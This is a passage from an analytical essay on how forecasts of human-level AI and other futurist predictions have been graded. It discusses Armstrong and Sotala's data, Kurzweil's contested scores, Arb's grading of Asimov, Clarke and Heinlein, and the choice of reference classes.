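A more important bias came from who chose to make public statements. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one had a median 2 years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts puts the gap at roughly a decade, while AI Impacts (2015) puts it at somewhat less. The comparison is rough because the groups match only approximately and Kruel's interviews are counted among both the surveys and the statements.

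The gap probably has several causes. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it. Someone who expects it in a century usually writes about something else. Compilers can also widen the gap. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. An earlier version of the data recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. In another case, people seem to have chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers entered the first answer as a forecast of 70 years and ignored the other two.

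If public statements give dates about a decade early, judging the field by them makes researchers as a whole look more optimistic than they were, as the 1972 poll also suggests.

### How much clustering would chance produce?

Armstrong and Sotala treated the number of forecasts 16 to 25 years ahead as a sign of bias, but they didn't say how many to expect without one. The following estimate is this reference's own calculation. Suppose forecasters' dates thin out steadily with distance, so that half lie within 30 years, three quarters within 60 and seven eighths within 90. Statisticians call this an exponential spread, and the share of dates more than t years away is

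Share beyond t years = 2^(−t/30)

About 69% of dates then lie more than 16 years away and 56% lie more than 25 years away, so about 13% lie between 16 and 25 years away. That would be 8 of the 62 "expert" predictions, but the study found 21.

The comparison slightly favours the joke, because Armstrong picked the band after seeing the data. In an earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he set out to test a stereotype of 20 to 30 years and found that 15 to 25 years fitted better. A fairer test uses the ten-year band that holds the most dates under the exponential spread. That is the first ten years, with 21% of the dates, or 13 of the 62, still well short of the 21 dates in Armstrong's band. So the dates in the original data do cluster.

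The clustering is uneven across groups. The same spread puts 23% of dates 10 to 25 years ahead and 18% beyond 75 years. Ordinary AI researchers' dates come close to this, with 27% and 23%, and in a group of about 23 people the difference in the nearer band is one person. AGI researchers and futurists account for most of the excess, and they are also the most likely to have known each other and read the same books.

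The fact that forecasts cluster around similar dates doesn't show why they do. A forecaster may pick twenty years because it is soon enough to sound important but far enough away to avoid embarrassment. But people who have the same evidence should also arrive at similar dates. Many experts knew the forecasts that Kurzweil and Moravec had derived from the growth of computing power, and Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suspects that these influenced many later opinions. Armstrong's impression, in a discussion under the post *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, was that forecasters rarely cited each other and that many dates were individual guesses. AI Impacts found weak evidence of a tendency to predict about 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes it.

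Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In an earlier analysis, Sotala kept one prediction per person and assumed that most people live to 80. He found that 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the expected death, and the rest ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after it.

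Some predicted dates would fall close to the forecaster's expected death by chance. If a 50-year-old who expects to live to 80 draws a date from the exponential spread, the date has about a 12% chance of falling within five years of death. That gives about 6 of 55 or 4 of 37, so the observed numbers are slightly higher than chance would produce. Data from AI Impacts offers better evidence against the theory. If people tied their forecasts to their own deaths, older forecasters would predict shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017).

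### Forecasts that could only fail

Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so each of the 95 dated forecasts of it had either failed already (15) or was still pending (80). Grading only the settled forecasts would therefore have given a hit rate of zero, however skilled the forecasters were.

Until an event occurs, every forecast of it that has come due has failed. Just before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, this was true of every dated forecast of a computer chess champion, including any that named 1996. A grader at that moment could have correctly said that forty years of such forecasts had all been wrong, but that record would have been a poor guide to what happened the following week.

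The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which lists Minsky's disputed quotation, has this design. It labels each forecast either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open" and has no label for forecasts that come true. Good's 1965 forecast is closed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033 is open. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* names Patrick Grady as the archive's creator and quotes his aim as "neither ridicule nor vindication".

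Until an event happens, we can tell which dated forecasts were too early but not which are too late. Todd (2026) describes a recent case in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, but no one could have shown this until almost two years after the survey.

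The same could happen to the 2012 collection. The median of Armstrong's dates is 2030, so at least half of the 95 predictions are for 2030 or later. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, all of those predictions would have been too late, and people could cite the collection as proof that the field underestimates its own progress.

Armstrong and Sotala thought it a bad sign for recent forecasts that the failed forecasts resembled the full set. AI Impacts replies that this inference is wrong. Forecasts with short waits come due first, so if forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have shorter waits than the full set. If the two look alike, later forecasters must have given fewer long waits than earlier ones did. The old failures therefore came from a different pattern of forecasting, which is, if anything, mildly good news for the recent forecasts.

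AI Impacts also compared forecasts made before and after 2000 directly and found them similar. At any distance into the future, the shares of each group expecting AI by then differ by at most about 15 percentage points. The correlation between the year a forecast was made and how many years away it put AI is only 0.13. So Armstrong and Sotala were probably right that old and new forecasts resemble each other, even though the failed forecasts couldn't show it. However, most of the data comes from a span of about twenty years, which leaves little time for forecasting habits to change.

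The early record is also missing the most sceptical forecasts. Armstrong found no dated forecast from before the 1990s that put human-level AI more than fifty years away. He explains that early doubters tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to record. The collection also leaves out the 26 experts in Michie's poll who answered "more than 50 years", because it reduced each survey to its median.

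### One event, counted fifteen times

The 15 failures all follow from the single fact that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, which means it had not arrived by 1980, 1985 or 2000 either. Finley's tornado record covered 2,803 separate occasions, but the dated forecasts for human-level AI all concern one event. Similarly, a hundred pollsters who all call the same election wrongly have been wrong about one election. This would hold even if Armstrong was right that the forecasters worked alone, because the same outcome would still determine whether each forecast was right.

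One non-event can still be evidence against optimists, and we can estimate how strong it is. The rest of the arithmetic here is again this reference's own. Imagine two people in 1970 who each think AI has the same small chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. One thinks that chance is high enough to make the median wait 20 years, and the other thinks the median wait is 100 years. For a median of m years, the chance that nothing has arrived after t years is

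Chance of no arrival = 2^(−t/m)

By 2012, 42 years had passed.

| Forecaster in 1970 | Median date | Chance given to no arrival by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist (median wait of 20 years) | 1990 | 2^(−42/20) = 23% |
| Sceptic (median wait of 100 years) | 2070 | 2^(−42/100) = 75% |

Armstrong's method would have counted the optimist's forecast as a failure in 1990, though the optimist had always given a 50% chance of waiting beyond 1990 and almost a one-in-four chance of waiting beyond 2012. The sceptic gave about three times as much probability to the actual outcome, no human-level AI by 2012, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 3 to 1. By 2012, someone who had started out thinking both views equally likely should have put about 76% on the sceptic's, while someone who had started out favouring the optimist by 10 to 1 should still have favoured the optimist by about 3 to 1.

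The ratio stays at 3 to 1 however many people held the optimist's view. A grader who treated 15 such optimists as 15 independent failures would multiply 3.2 by itself 15 times and get odds of nearly 40 million to 1. Those odds would be right for 15 unrelated inventions, none of which had appeared after 42 years. Further years without human-level AI add evidence slowly. By 2026 the chance of no arrival is 14% on the optimist's forecast and 68% on the other forecaster's, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1.

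The forecaster's confidence matters much more than the number of forecasters. Suppose the optimist's forecast had been a bell curve that gave AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 1980 and 2000. The optimist would then have given only about a 1.4% chance to no arrival by 2012, and the evidence would favour the sceptic by more than 50 to 1. Simon's statement that machines "will be capable" of any human work within twenty years sounds similarly confident, so its failure should count heavily against the view he expressed. Most of the other forecasters in the collection didn't say how sure they were, so the strength of the evidence from their forecasts is mostly guesswork.

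### Is a constant twenty years a mistake?

The exponential forecaster, who assumes the same chance of arrival every year, could say "twenty years away" for decades without contradiction. After ten years without AI, the median wait would still be 20 years, just as a coin that has come up tails five times is no more likely to come up heads on the next toss. AI Impacts similarly says that some reasonable expectations about AI look the same after time has passed.

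But few people can be certain what the yearly chance is, and someone who isn't certain should learn from the delay. A person who in 1970 thought the optimist and the sceptic equally likely to be right would have a median wait of about 40 years. By 2012, with human-level AI still not built, the same person would lean towards the sceptic, and the median wait from then on would be about 67 years. To keep saying "forty years" in 2012, the person would need other evidence that AI had come closer, such as progress on easier problems. So if forecasters keep giving the same horizon, it is fair to ask what they have learned since the last date passed.

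From a chart of individual forecasts and surveys, Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the median date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspects that people tend to choose that range when they have no idea when a technology will arrive, because ten years feels like the earliest reasonable date without a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty feels overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. He suggested testing this on old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers. If people gave the same range for inventions that came quickly and those that came slowly, the range would be weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

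Some recent forecasts still fit the joke. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition requires an AI system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, 24 years away, and the median superforecaster (someone selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) expects it in 2047. Combined with the 80%, the experts' date implies only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which they think artificial general intelligence is more likely than not is later.

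Several forecasts of human-level AI have shortened in recent years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting website Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020. In February 2026 it was 2033, seven years away, although that was two years later than the forecasters had said a year before. In a survey of published AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. These groups differ in their definitions and in who takes part, but 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. Its *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as putting AI "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024 and "only a few years" away by June 2026.

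The new forecasts with the earliest dates can soon be checked. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November 2026 that AI that can replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. If neither has happened by then, their forecast will have been poor and will count as one miss, however many other people named the same year.

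A grader who wants more than one outcome has to look at nearer and more varied events. Armstrong and Sotala noted that forecasters such as Kurzweil make many smaller predictions along the way to human-level AI, and thought that graders can and should assess these.

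## Chance as the baseline, and the problem of difficulty

Lists of smaller, more varied predictions give a grader many outcomes to count. A coin toss is a fair baseline for that count when each question has two answers that looked equally likely beforehand, which is seldom true of predictions about technology. In 1999, a forecast that computers would get faster was almost certain to come true, and a forecast that tourists would be visiting Mars by 2009 was almost certain to fail. A list can mix the two kinds in any proportion, yet people often say that a forecaster who got half right did no better than tossing a coin.

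Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 predictions. Ten had a 95% chance of coming true when she wrote them, and ten had a 5% chance. If she knows only what everybody knew, she should get about 10 hits, 9.5 from the first ten and 0.5 from the others, so a hit rate of 50% shows no skill. A second forecaster makes ten predictions that each had a 5% chance, and four come true. His hit rate is only 40%, but the expected number of hits was 0.5, and luck alone would produce four or more in about one such list in a thousand.

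The general rule is a sum:

Expected hits = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

Here qᵢ is the chance a well-informed person would have given prediction i at the time. If we count wrong predictions, as with Finley's tornadoes, the first forecaster's skill score is 1 − 10/10 = 0 and the second's is 1 − 6/9.5 = 0.37. A perfect record needs the same correction. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side.

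The one-in-a-thousand figure is correct only if the four hits were independent. If all four followed from one invention, they would be closer to a single lucky guess. The bigger obstacle is that old predictions almost never include the q's, so somebody has to supply them decades later.

### Kurzweil's scores, from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another version of his self-assessment, which covers 108 predictions from the same book and grades 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% combined.

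Armstrong was dissatisfied with the available ratings, so he organised his own and published them as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through the forum Less Wrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and marked each one true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people rated some or all of the statements, giving 531 ratings. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the same statements. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

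Luu used a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited a Wikipedia page to support the 86%, so Luu graded the version of the page that was online at the time.

| Grader | Predictions | What counts as a hit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or only a few years late | 86% |
| Kurzweil | The same 147 | Entirely correct | 78% |
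| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | The same 105 | True | 12% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | True as written | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all their ratings, including about one in ten that said "cannot decide".

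Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and his graders' score. He counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, which added 8 percentage points to his score. One was a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, which IBM was then building for 2012. Kurzweil argues that he specified decades, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair reply to someone who said "never". But Armstrong also told his volunteers to count anything that had come true by 2011, and they still gave Kurzweil 42%.

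Allowing much more time would change the results more. Some readers suggested that most of the 2009 predictions had come true by 2019, and Armstrong expected the score to rise with time because many predictions, once true, stay true. A list graded without deadlines can hardly score worse over time, just as dated forecasts of human-level AI could only fail until such a machine existed.

Most of the gap between 86% and 42% seems to come from how graders read ordinary words such as "common" and "most". Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people clipped music players to their sleeves and wore jackets with pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He objects, with some reason, to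 critics who take "personal computer" to mean the kind of product sold under that name.

Armstrong's instructions, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, required the volunteers to ask what someone in 1999 would have understood by a prediction and whether that person could have profited from believing it. They could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. The volunteers may have made mistakes, since people who don't follow new products can mark a true prediction false. Kurzweil says that critics did this with translation software for phones, which became popular in the last months of 2009.

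How far ahead a prediction looks also matters. The volunteers' figure fell from 42% for 2009 predictions to 24% for 2019 predictions, and well over half of Luu's list is for 2019. So the 86% and the 7% mostly describe different predictions, although people quote them as competing grades for the same set.

Half of the favourable ratings in the second exercise were only "weakly true", so partial credit adds 12 percentage points. Luu thinks even the remaining 12% is misleading because it is a share of ratings, and people quote it as a share of predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out closest to "true". That method is harsh, though, because a prediction counts as "true" only if graders are nearly unanimous. If 20 graders say "true" and 10 say "weakly false", the average is "weakly true". His criticism is stronger for the first exercise, which had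 about three ratings per statement, though Armstrong found that giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference.

Compound claims can raise or lower a score. Kurzweil predicted computers with good screens in sizes from rings and pins up to thin books, and graded himself essentially correct. Luu graded a similar entry on his list as wrong, because the book was the only one of the listed sizes that people used. Kurzweil also predicted that long-distance travel would use intelligent roads and that local roads would stay mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the prediction scored 50% even though its main claim had failed.

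Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. The volunteers unanimously marked five of the 2019 statements false, all about convincing virtual reality, so one mistaken expectation produced five misses. Nobody has scored the same text both whole and split, so it is unknown how many points of the gap come from splitting.

These scores don't show whether Kurzweil beat chance. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was "much higher" than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he replied that it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. He thought the predictions seemed specific, such as the one that most conflicts would be between nations and small bands of terrorists. The volunteers' ratings don't measure how difficult the predictions were, because he had told them not to penalise trivial ones.

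Luu tries to account for difficulty. He accepts that 7% accuracy might be respectable if every prediction were as bold as unlimited life expectancy by 2011, but only if some of the bold ones came true. He says Kurzweil's correct predictions on the list were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse. Armstrong's volunteers gave their highest average rating to the prediction that an underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong argues that this was far from certain in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes. He and Luu agree that the prediction was right but would disagree about how much credit it deserves.

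### Three science-fiction writers

Arb Research, the consultancy that graded the science-fiction writers for Karnofsky, tried to rate the difficulty of predictions on a scale. Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for entertaining readers, so choosing them did not favor accurate predictors. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. It searched for predictions with text-matching software and by reading, and left out the fiction. Arb and its contractors then graded each prediction as right or wrong, with a third grade for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then ignored predictions that looked less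 than 30 years ahead.

The graders also rated difficulty in five steps:

1. People already generally knew it.
2. Experts agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but on trend.
4. It was above trend, or oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

Karnofsky calls steps 4 and 5 difficult. His hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column of this table counts as misses.

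| Writer | All: right / wrong | Hit rate | Difficult: right / wrong | Hit rate | All, if ambiguous means wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 44% | 10 / 11 | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 47% | 14 / 10 | 58% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 32% | 1 / 16 | 6% | 28% |
| Together | 171 / 218 | 44% | 25 / 37 | 40% | 37% |

Karnofsky asks whether getting about half of one's predictions right is good, or "no more impressive" than listing possibilities and flipping a coin for each. He answers that it depends on how difficult the predictions were, which is hard to assess systematically, so readers have to look at the predictions themselves. Asimov impressed him most. Writing in 1964 about 2014, Asimov predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles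 to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's hits impressed Karnofsky less because many of them were predictions that progress would be unexciting.

Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel. He also wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it. Predicting both outcomes guarantees a 50% hit rate on that question.

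Karnofsky's overall verdict of "fine" is close to Arb's own summary in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* (Leech 2022), which is that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky notes that a grading of *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, also found about 45% of its forecasts accurate, and he sees a pattern of 40% to 50% on interesting predictions. But two other studies he mentions found 76% and 37%, and he admits that such numbers mean little without a sense of how hard the predictions were, which is also true of the numbers that fit the pattern.

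### Luu's objections and the disputes over single grades

Luu counted a futurist's prediction as right only if it was right as written. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, 10%. The others made too few gradable predictions for a reliable figure, and almost none of those came true. For contrast, he graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and counted 4.5 as right. He concluded that the futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas to subjects they barely understood and did not learn from their mistakes.

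Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Leaving out near misses raises the hit rate, and Luu would not have graded many of the predictions in Arb's data because they are so vague. Arb marked a passage by Asimov on computers in professional sport as right, though it consists mainly of questions, such as whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. Luu also excludes anything that a writer said "may" happen. That rule would remove one of Clarke's better-looking hits, a 1960 remark that "we may one day" have machines that build solid objects from the atoms up. Arb counted it as a correct prediction of 3D printing.

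Even so, Luu thinks the three writers would score well above his futurists if graded more strictly. He and Karnofsky therefore roughly agree on who did better, but disagree on whether the better record is good enough to justify trusting today's long-range forecasts. The predictions also differed in difficulty, which complicates the ranking. Luu points out that some of the writers' correct predictions said only that an existing trend, such as worry about pollution, would become somewhat stronger. His futurists, by contrast, predicted nanotube computers and space colonies.

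Arb offered $5 for every cell in its spreadsheet that it changed after a complaint, and the complaints show how much a grade can depend on how the prediction is interpreted. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb's data collector defended the grade, replying that the passage is about elderly people retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people.

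The same reader challenged Heinlein's forecast that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, which Arb had marked right. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the forecast was simply wrong. Another reader asked why Asimov had expected permanent cities in space within ten years of 1990. Arb found that the prediction probably extended as far as the year 3000, and reclassified it as pending.

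Difficulty ratings changed as well. In 1964, Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. This is Karnofsky's favourite Clarke prediction, but Arb lowered its rating from difficult to "on trend" while Karnofsky was writing, and Karnofsky disagreed. Clarke has only 11 settled predictions in Karnofsky's strictest category, so adding or removing one hit changes that hit rate by four or five points.

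### A baseline that nobody wrote down

Calling a prediction difficult means saying that it had a low chance of coming true when the forecaster made it. The rating gives no number for that chance, which is q in the calculation above, but our judgment of the writers' skill depends on it. Together the three writers got 25 of 62 difficult predictions right, and we can work out their skill for different guesses at q.

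| Average chance of a difficult prediction | Hits expected | Hits scored | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 25 | +0.34 |
| 25% | 16 | 25 | +0.20 |
| 40% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 50% | 31 | 25 | −0.19 |

A rating scale without probabilities can't show how well the writers predicted. If "above trend, or oddly detailed" describes a claim with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, they were excellent forecasters, but if the chance was 40%, they knew no more than an informed person of the time.

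Arb's difficulty ratings don't seem to track probability well. Predictions in steps 1 to 3 were supposedly common knowledge, expert consensus or at least on trend, so they should have come true much more often than the difficult ones. They came true 45% of the time (146 of 327), against 40% for the difficult ones. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true more often than their other predictions. The guessed dates may have turned some safe predictions into misses, and trends can break, but such a small gap is hard to explain if the ratings measured how likely each claim had looked.

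Some individual ratings in Arb's file for Clarke also look odd. In a 1986 book, a character starts "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002. This has a rating of 1, which is for things that people already generally knew. Flying cars get a 2, for expert consensus. A statement from the same book that space exploration had made no tangible progress from 1973 to 1993 gets a 4, although 13 of those 20 years had passed by 1986.

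The difficulty ratings affect the scores as well as which predictions are called difficult. In the file, a correct prediction earns its difficulty rating divided by five, multiplied by one factor for its relevance to technology and another for the number of years ahead. Clarke's 1986 forecast of microphones that can tell a voice from a cough has a difficulty of 3 and earns 0.91. With a rating of 4, it would have earned about 1.21, a third more.

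Graders who know the outcome can misjudge difficulty in either direction. A prediction that came true may look easier than it was because its subject is now part of daily life. Leech has described smirking at a claim and then realising that it was true under a different name. A prediction that failed may look wilder than it did in 1950, which would push misses into the difficult group and might explain part of Heinlein's 1 out of 17. The top step of the scale, "prescient", is also a problem because the word describes predictions that came true.

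### Rating difficulty without hindsight

One remedy is to have one person rate a prediction's difficulty and another check its outcome, without telling the first person the result. This can't work for flying cars, because everyone knows how those turned out, but it could work for narrow technical claims. Clarke wrote in 1950 that rocket engines might eventually expel their exhaust at 4 to 4.5 kilometres a second. Few people today could say whether engines reached that speed, so a historian of engineering could read the literature of 1950 and estimate how likely it seemed then.

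When the outcome is famous, graders can also rely on texts from the period instead of their own impressions. Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster rate. Luu recalls that around 2000 the industry's published plans and even undergraduate courses treated the recent speed-up in chip-making as temporary. If a grader confirmed this from documents, they would rate Kurzweil's forecast as a long shot based on what specialists wrote at the time, not on its failure. The grader would still have to estimate a probability from the documents, and two graders could read the same textbook as implying 10% or 20%. That is a smaller disagreement than one between 10% and 40%, and others could check it against the source.

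Readers of Armstrong's results proposed using predictions made before the outcomes were known as baselines. One suggested asking ordinary people which of a forecaster's new predictions they believed, then comparing their record with the forecaster's ten years later. Another remembered reading Kurzweil's book when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would be a rival forecast from the same year, though the comparison would favor the reader, because judging someone else's idea is easier than having it. A third proposed grading a 1998 book of predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. It contains over a hundred testable claims, including a cure for most cancers by 2008. If Kurzweil's predictions could not beat McMoneagle's under the same rules, Kurzweil's hit rate would mean little.

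Using several independent graders helps show how much a grade depends on who gives it. In Armstrong's second exercise, the volunteers' ratings of a statement differed from their average by about one step on the five-step scale, compared with 1.4 steps if ratings had been spread evenly over the scale. Publishing that spread shows readers which grades are reliable, and the 12-point gap between Armstrong's volunteers and the Youtopia group shows how much the choice of graders can matter. Adding graders doesn't remove hindsight, though, because they all know the outcomes.

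Language models could make such gradings much less work. Arb's took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In early 2025 Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether models could find and score the predictions in one Asimov newspaper article. Arb had found 14 there. OpenAI's o1 found 10 of them and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Two of the four it missed concerned birth rates, which it may have treated as irrelevant to technology, and it seems to have merged the other two with similar claims about space. From run to run, o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions, and an older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17.

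Spicer expected about 90% agreement if he gave the model more examples of Arb's scoring. The model would then be a faster copy of Arb's graders, including their habits, and a poorer check on them. He left difficulty out because he expected it to be "trickier". Better models alone won't solve this, because a model that has read about everything since 1964 has at least as much hindsight as a person.

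*Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a request for suggestions, asks what would give readers confidence in a model's gradings. One answer is to make the model support every probability it assigns with quotations from the forecaster's own time, which readers can look up. Another is to use a model trained only on texts from before the prediction, which could not know the outcome. For predictions from the 1950s, though, such a model would have far less text to learn from.

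## Past frequencies and the choice of reference class

A grader can count how often similar things happened in the past, which gives a number other people can check, instead of relying on someone's impression of how difficult a prediction looked. Estimating a new case from such a count is called *reference class forecasting*, and it requires setting aside most of what seems special about the case.

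Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo popularised the idea of forecasting from similar past cases in 1993, with a story about a school curriculum. Kahneman was on a team writing the curriculum, and its members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo called the guess from the team's own plans the "inside view" and the count of similar cases the "outside view".

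The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure for public works. In 2004 he and the consultancy COWI advised the British government on how far past rail projects had overrun their budgets. They recommended adding 40% to the estimate for a new railway for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The method works for railways because many exist, their costs are on record, and a new railway is much like an old one. Predictions about AI don't fully meet any of these conditions.

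### One case, many classes

Any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an event can differ in each. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor borrow an example from Philip Tetlock. In 2015 people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The past frequencies in these classes don't determine which class to use. A narrower class has members more like the new case but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only Greece.

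Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main theories of probability all face it, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief, although many philosophers think it is a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so that a driver has one chance of crashing given her age and another given her car, and neither is "the" chance. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which of the two to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice of data might change a crash estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate, but for AI the choice can change the estimate by a factor of 20.

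People have proposed at least four reference classes for predictions about human-level AI. The best known is the set of earlier forecasts of it, which Armstrong and Sotala used. A second is mathematical conjectures, meaning statements that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, published by AI Impacts, suggests that how long conjectures take to settle may be a guide to open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are alike.

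Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), used the conjectures as a reference class and added two others, technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He took human-level AI to mean programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

| Class | What happened in it | Verdict on human-level AI |
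|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecasts of human-level AI | All 15 that had come due by 2012 failed | Distrust any date |
| Technologies a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, after a median of 75 years | Likely in the end, perhaps after a century |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Half settled within about 117 years | About 0.6% a year |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two so far, on Davidson's assumption | Less than 0.8% a year |

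The verdicts don't strictly contradict one another, since a technology can be achievable even if every prediction of when it would arrive was wrong. But the top row alone gives a very different impression from the second row alone.

### Dartmouth as a forecast and as a project

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop shows how much the choice of reference class can matter for a single document. Armstrong and colleagues treated it as a prediction and judged it very wrong, and in a collection of AI forecasts it counts as another early failure.

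A project manager would see the Dartmouth proposal as a plan, with a scope, a team of ten and a two-month schedule, details that long-range forecasters rarely give. This suggests comparing it with other ambitious research projects. Some succeeded, such as the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and others fell short, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which aimed to build a new type of intelligent computer. In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled nuclear fusion and that commercial fusion power was two decades away. He withdrew the claim about his experiment within months, and there was still no fusion power station by the end of 1978. Next to Cockcroft, the Dartmouth organisers look like ordinary scientists who expected too much of their own field. Grant applicants also tend to fit the work to the time and money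 on offer, and the organisers were asking a foundation to pay for one summer.

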